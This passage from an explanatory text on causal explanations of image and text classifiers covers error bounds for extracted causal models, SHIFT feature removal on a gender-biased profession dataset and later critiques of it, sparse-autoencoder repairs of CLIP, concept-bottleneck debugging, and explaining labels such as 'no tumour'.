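The racket model isn't a tree, because R affects both F and C. In a tree, every input has only one route to the label, so holding an intermediate variable fixed just cancels the changes below it and can't create a new cause among the inputs. The fast method therefore covers the models in which intermediate variables don't affect which inputs are causes.

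### How errors in the model affect the explanation

An extracted model is rarely exact, so its values of α and β may differ from the network's. The bounds below are an original, unpublished calculation.

Suppose that X = x has a β of 0.97 in the extracted model, meaning that the model predicts the outcome in 97 per cent of contexts when a researcher sets X to x. Suppose also that the model and the network disagree about the outcome of this intervention in at most 5 per cent of contexts. Then β in the network is at least 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92.

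This bound requires an error rate for that particular intervention. If 5 per cent is only an average over 20 equally weighted interventions, the error rates add up to 20 × 5 = 100 per cent. All the error could fall on this one intervention while the other 19 match perfectly, so β in the network could be anything from 0 to 1. In general, with an average error of ε over m interventions,

β in the network ≥ β in the model − mε

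To guarantee 0.92 from an average over 20 interventions, the average error would have to be 0.25 per cent or less.

If X consists of input features, measuring β directly in the network is easier. A researcher can set X to x in 1,000 randomly chosen contexts and count how often the outcome follows. If β is 0.97, this estimate has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

α is more sensitive to errors because it counts only contexts in which the stated fact and the outcome both hold. If these make up 10 per cent of all contexts, and the model gives the wrong verdict about causes in 5 per cent of all contexts, the errors could affect half of the cases that α counts. Rare labels are especially vulnerable to this.

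Running the network can confirm some of the model's verdicts about a single image. If the model implies that one variable is a cause by itself, one run is enough. That run sets the variable to its alternative value, holds the others as the model indicates, and shows whether the label changes. Confirming that two variables are a cause only jointly takes far more work, because it requires showing that neither is enough by itself under any choice of held variables. With ten two-valued variables besides the label, that can take 2 × 2⁹ = 1,024 further runs.

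### Removing irrelevant features from a profession classifier

If an explanation correctly identifies what a network relies on, people should be able to use it to correct the network. Marks and colleagues tested this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with SHIFT, a method in which a person inspects the features that affect a classifier's output and removes those irrelevant to the intended task.

The researchers trained classifiers on short professional biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so a classifier could learn gender instead of profession and make no errors on the training set. The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. They built one classifier on Pythia-70M and another on Gemma-2-2B, both language models, and found 67 sparse autoencoder features that mattered in the first and 46 in the second. After reading examples of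 the text that activated each feature, they judged 55 of the 67 and 43 of the 46 irrelevant to profession and set them to zero. They then retrained the last layer on the same biased training set.

The table gives test-set accuracy in per cent. "Gender" is how often the output matches the person's gender, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession.

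| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
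| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Neurons chosen using test labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT did about as well as training on balanced data, although it never used a label that separated gender from profession. Removing neurons worked much worse, even when Marks and colleagues chose them using such labels, because the neurons that encoded gender also encoded profession. In Gemma, when features were removed without retraining, the classifier did much worse than the concept bottleneck.

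The experiment supports the choice of variables more than the links between them, since SHIFT needs only a list of influential features and a way to interpret them. The researchers who judged the features had also designed the task, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal.

### Later tests of SHIFT

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* shows that the task was easier than it looked. Ten of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed from Pythia come from the output of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a vector. Removing only these ten gave an accuracy of 85.6 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 72.3 per cent, close to the results for removing all 55. Removing only the other 45 gave an accuracy of 84 per cent and a worst-group accuracy of 58.5 per cent.

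The post also describes a method that needs no autoencoder. It deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biased training data, then trains a simple classifier on an early layer of Pythia. The classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and 89.2 per cent in the worst group. The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test of SHIFT, not that SHIFT is a bad method. That seems right, because an explanation with intermediate variables is useful for signals that can't be removed by deleting a list of words.

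Other researchers automated the procedure. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) uses a probe for the unwanted signal to pick the features, so no person has to judge them. Its score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the features achieves:

score = (accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

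By this measure, the human choices in the original experiment score 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma before retraining. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, includes an automated version that also covers product reviews.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that this automated score is a poor measure of an autoencoder's quality. When the test removed 500 features, the score fell as training went on, when it should have risen. When the test removed only ten, the score still fell for two of four autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, removing many features made the score correlate negatively with true quality. Chanin advises against using the score to evaluate autoencoders. The paper did not test features chosen by people, so it does not contradict the original result, but good scores on the automated version are weak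 evidence for SHIFT.

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) reports a more encouraging result for Gemma-2-9B. Removing selected features reduced the model's racial and gender stereotypes about professions without harming its ability to recognise which group a name suggests. Choosing features by their effect on the output worked better than choosing them by correlation for these stereotypes, but worse for stereotypes about education.

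### Repairing image classifiers

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, removed features from the image model CLIP. One task was to tell waterbirds from land birds when the background usually, but not always, fits the bird. Another was to tell men from women in celebrity photographs where hair colour is a misleading cue. They removed whichever features were more active on average when the misleading cue was present, so nobody had to interpret the features.

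| Task | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, best layer | 92.8 → 93.6 | 77.8 → 81.1 |
| Birds, best layer | 68.8 → 72.0 | 22.4 → 24.6 |

These gains are small, and they come from the best of 12 layers. In the bird task, accuracy for the worst group stayed far below the 50 per cent that guessing would give. When Joseph and colleagues accepted losses of up to 4 per cent in other groups, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7 per cent for celebrities and 36.6 per cent for birds.

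They had more success with pictures on which someone had written a misleading word, such as "tiger" across a different object. Removing 495 of 49,152 features raised accuracy on three collections of such pictures from 66 to 72 per cent, 63 to 67 per cent and 54 to 79 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 percentage points.

Human judgement plays a larger part in Enouen and Galhotra (2025), *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*. Their image classifiers are concept bottlenecks, so the intermediate variables are part of the design and nobody has to extract them. A user looks at an explanation of each concept and marks the undesirable ones, such as backgrounds in a bird classifier. The program removes these and then retrains the network in three stages:

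1. It records how strongly each training image activates the marked concepts.
2. It gives more weight to images in which those concepts don't fit their usual label, such as a waterbird on grass.
3. It alters images in which they do fit, for example by blending a picture of bamboo into a waterbird's watery background.

The whole procedure raised worst-group accuracy by up to 26 per cent over the original classifier. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why removing concepts is not enough by itself. The remaining concepts may still carry some of the unwanted information, and the network may have relied so heavily on the removed concepts that it performs badly without them. The second reason may also explain why SHIFT needed retraining in Gemma.

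An unstable explanation can be a sign of irrelevant features. *Certified Circuits* (2026) keeps only the parts of a network that remain in the explanation when the set of example images changes slightly. For the class "digital watch", the method kept neurons that respond to watch faces and dropped many that respond to hands and wrists. The resulting circuit was 34 per cent smaller than the ordinary one and 26 per cent more accurate. This improves the explanation without changing the classifier, but an engineer could check the dropped neurons for irrelevant features.

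### Evidence from human participants

None of these studies tests whether an extracted causal model helps people understand a classifier better than a pixel map does. The closest evidence concerns individual variables. In a study by Marks and colleagues, crowdworkers rated autoencoder features in Pythia as significantly easier to interpret than neurons. They also rated features from the extracted graphs as easier to interpret than randomly chosen ones. The five doctoral students in Kerrigan and colleagues' study had more trouble interpreting the features of a news classifier. Enouen and Galhotra had real users choose which concepts to remove, which tests whether the users' choices improve the network but not how well they understand it.

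Claims about pixel explanations need the same caution. Kelly and Chockler say they don't mean to imply that causal explanations are easier to interpret than other kinds.

Researchers could give one group of participants a pixel map and another an extracted model, then ask both to predict the label after a change to the image. An exact depth-two model makes the same predictions for such changes as a deeper one, so any advantage over the pixel map would come from having a few named variables to reason with. To test whether it helps to know the route through the hidden variables, researchers would have to ask participants to choose a repair inside the network, such as which of two hidden variables to edit.

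### Explaining why something is absent

Labels such as "no tumour" are hard to explain with pixels. Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that no existing tool could do it. Black-box tools such as ReX depend on ranking the pixels. But a tumour can be anywhere in the brain, so every pixel matters equally to the label "no tumour", and there is no obvious ranking.

Chockler and Halpern suggest covering the scan with a net of dark patches, spaced so closely that even the smallest tumour could not fit between them. This works because tumours look light on these scans. The same method would not explain why a picture contains no cat, since cats come in many colours. They also describe how a radiologist points out the most suspicious regions and says why they are not tumours. To imitate this, one can consider only images in which everything outside the suspicious regions has a neutral colour, but someone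 still has to decide which regions are suspicious.

Intermediate variables might supply the missing ranking, though this is a conjecture. Suppose a network divides the brain into 12 regions and reports a tumour if any region has both a light patch and a sharp edge. On a healthy scan, region 7 has a light patch but no sharp edge, and the other regions have neither.

In region 7, one change would produce the label "tumour", so the missing edge has a responsibility of 1. In every other region, both variables would have to change, so each has a responsibility of 1/2. Region 7 therefore ranks first, and the explanation would be that its light patch has no sharp edge. A doctor could see from this where the network came closest to reporting a tumour. To show that the label was justified across the whole scan, the explanation would also have to rule out the other 11 regions, which takes 11 more facts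 instead of thousands of pixels.

The idea depends on how the network reaches "no tumour". It might respond to signs of healthy tissue, or give that label by default when it detects nothing else. In either case, the extracted model might contain no variables for suspicious regions, so a researcher would have to check whether it does before using such a ranking.
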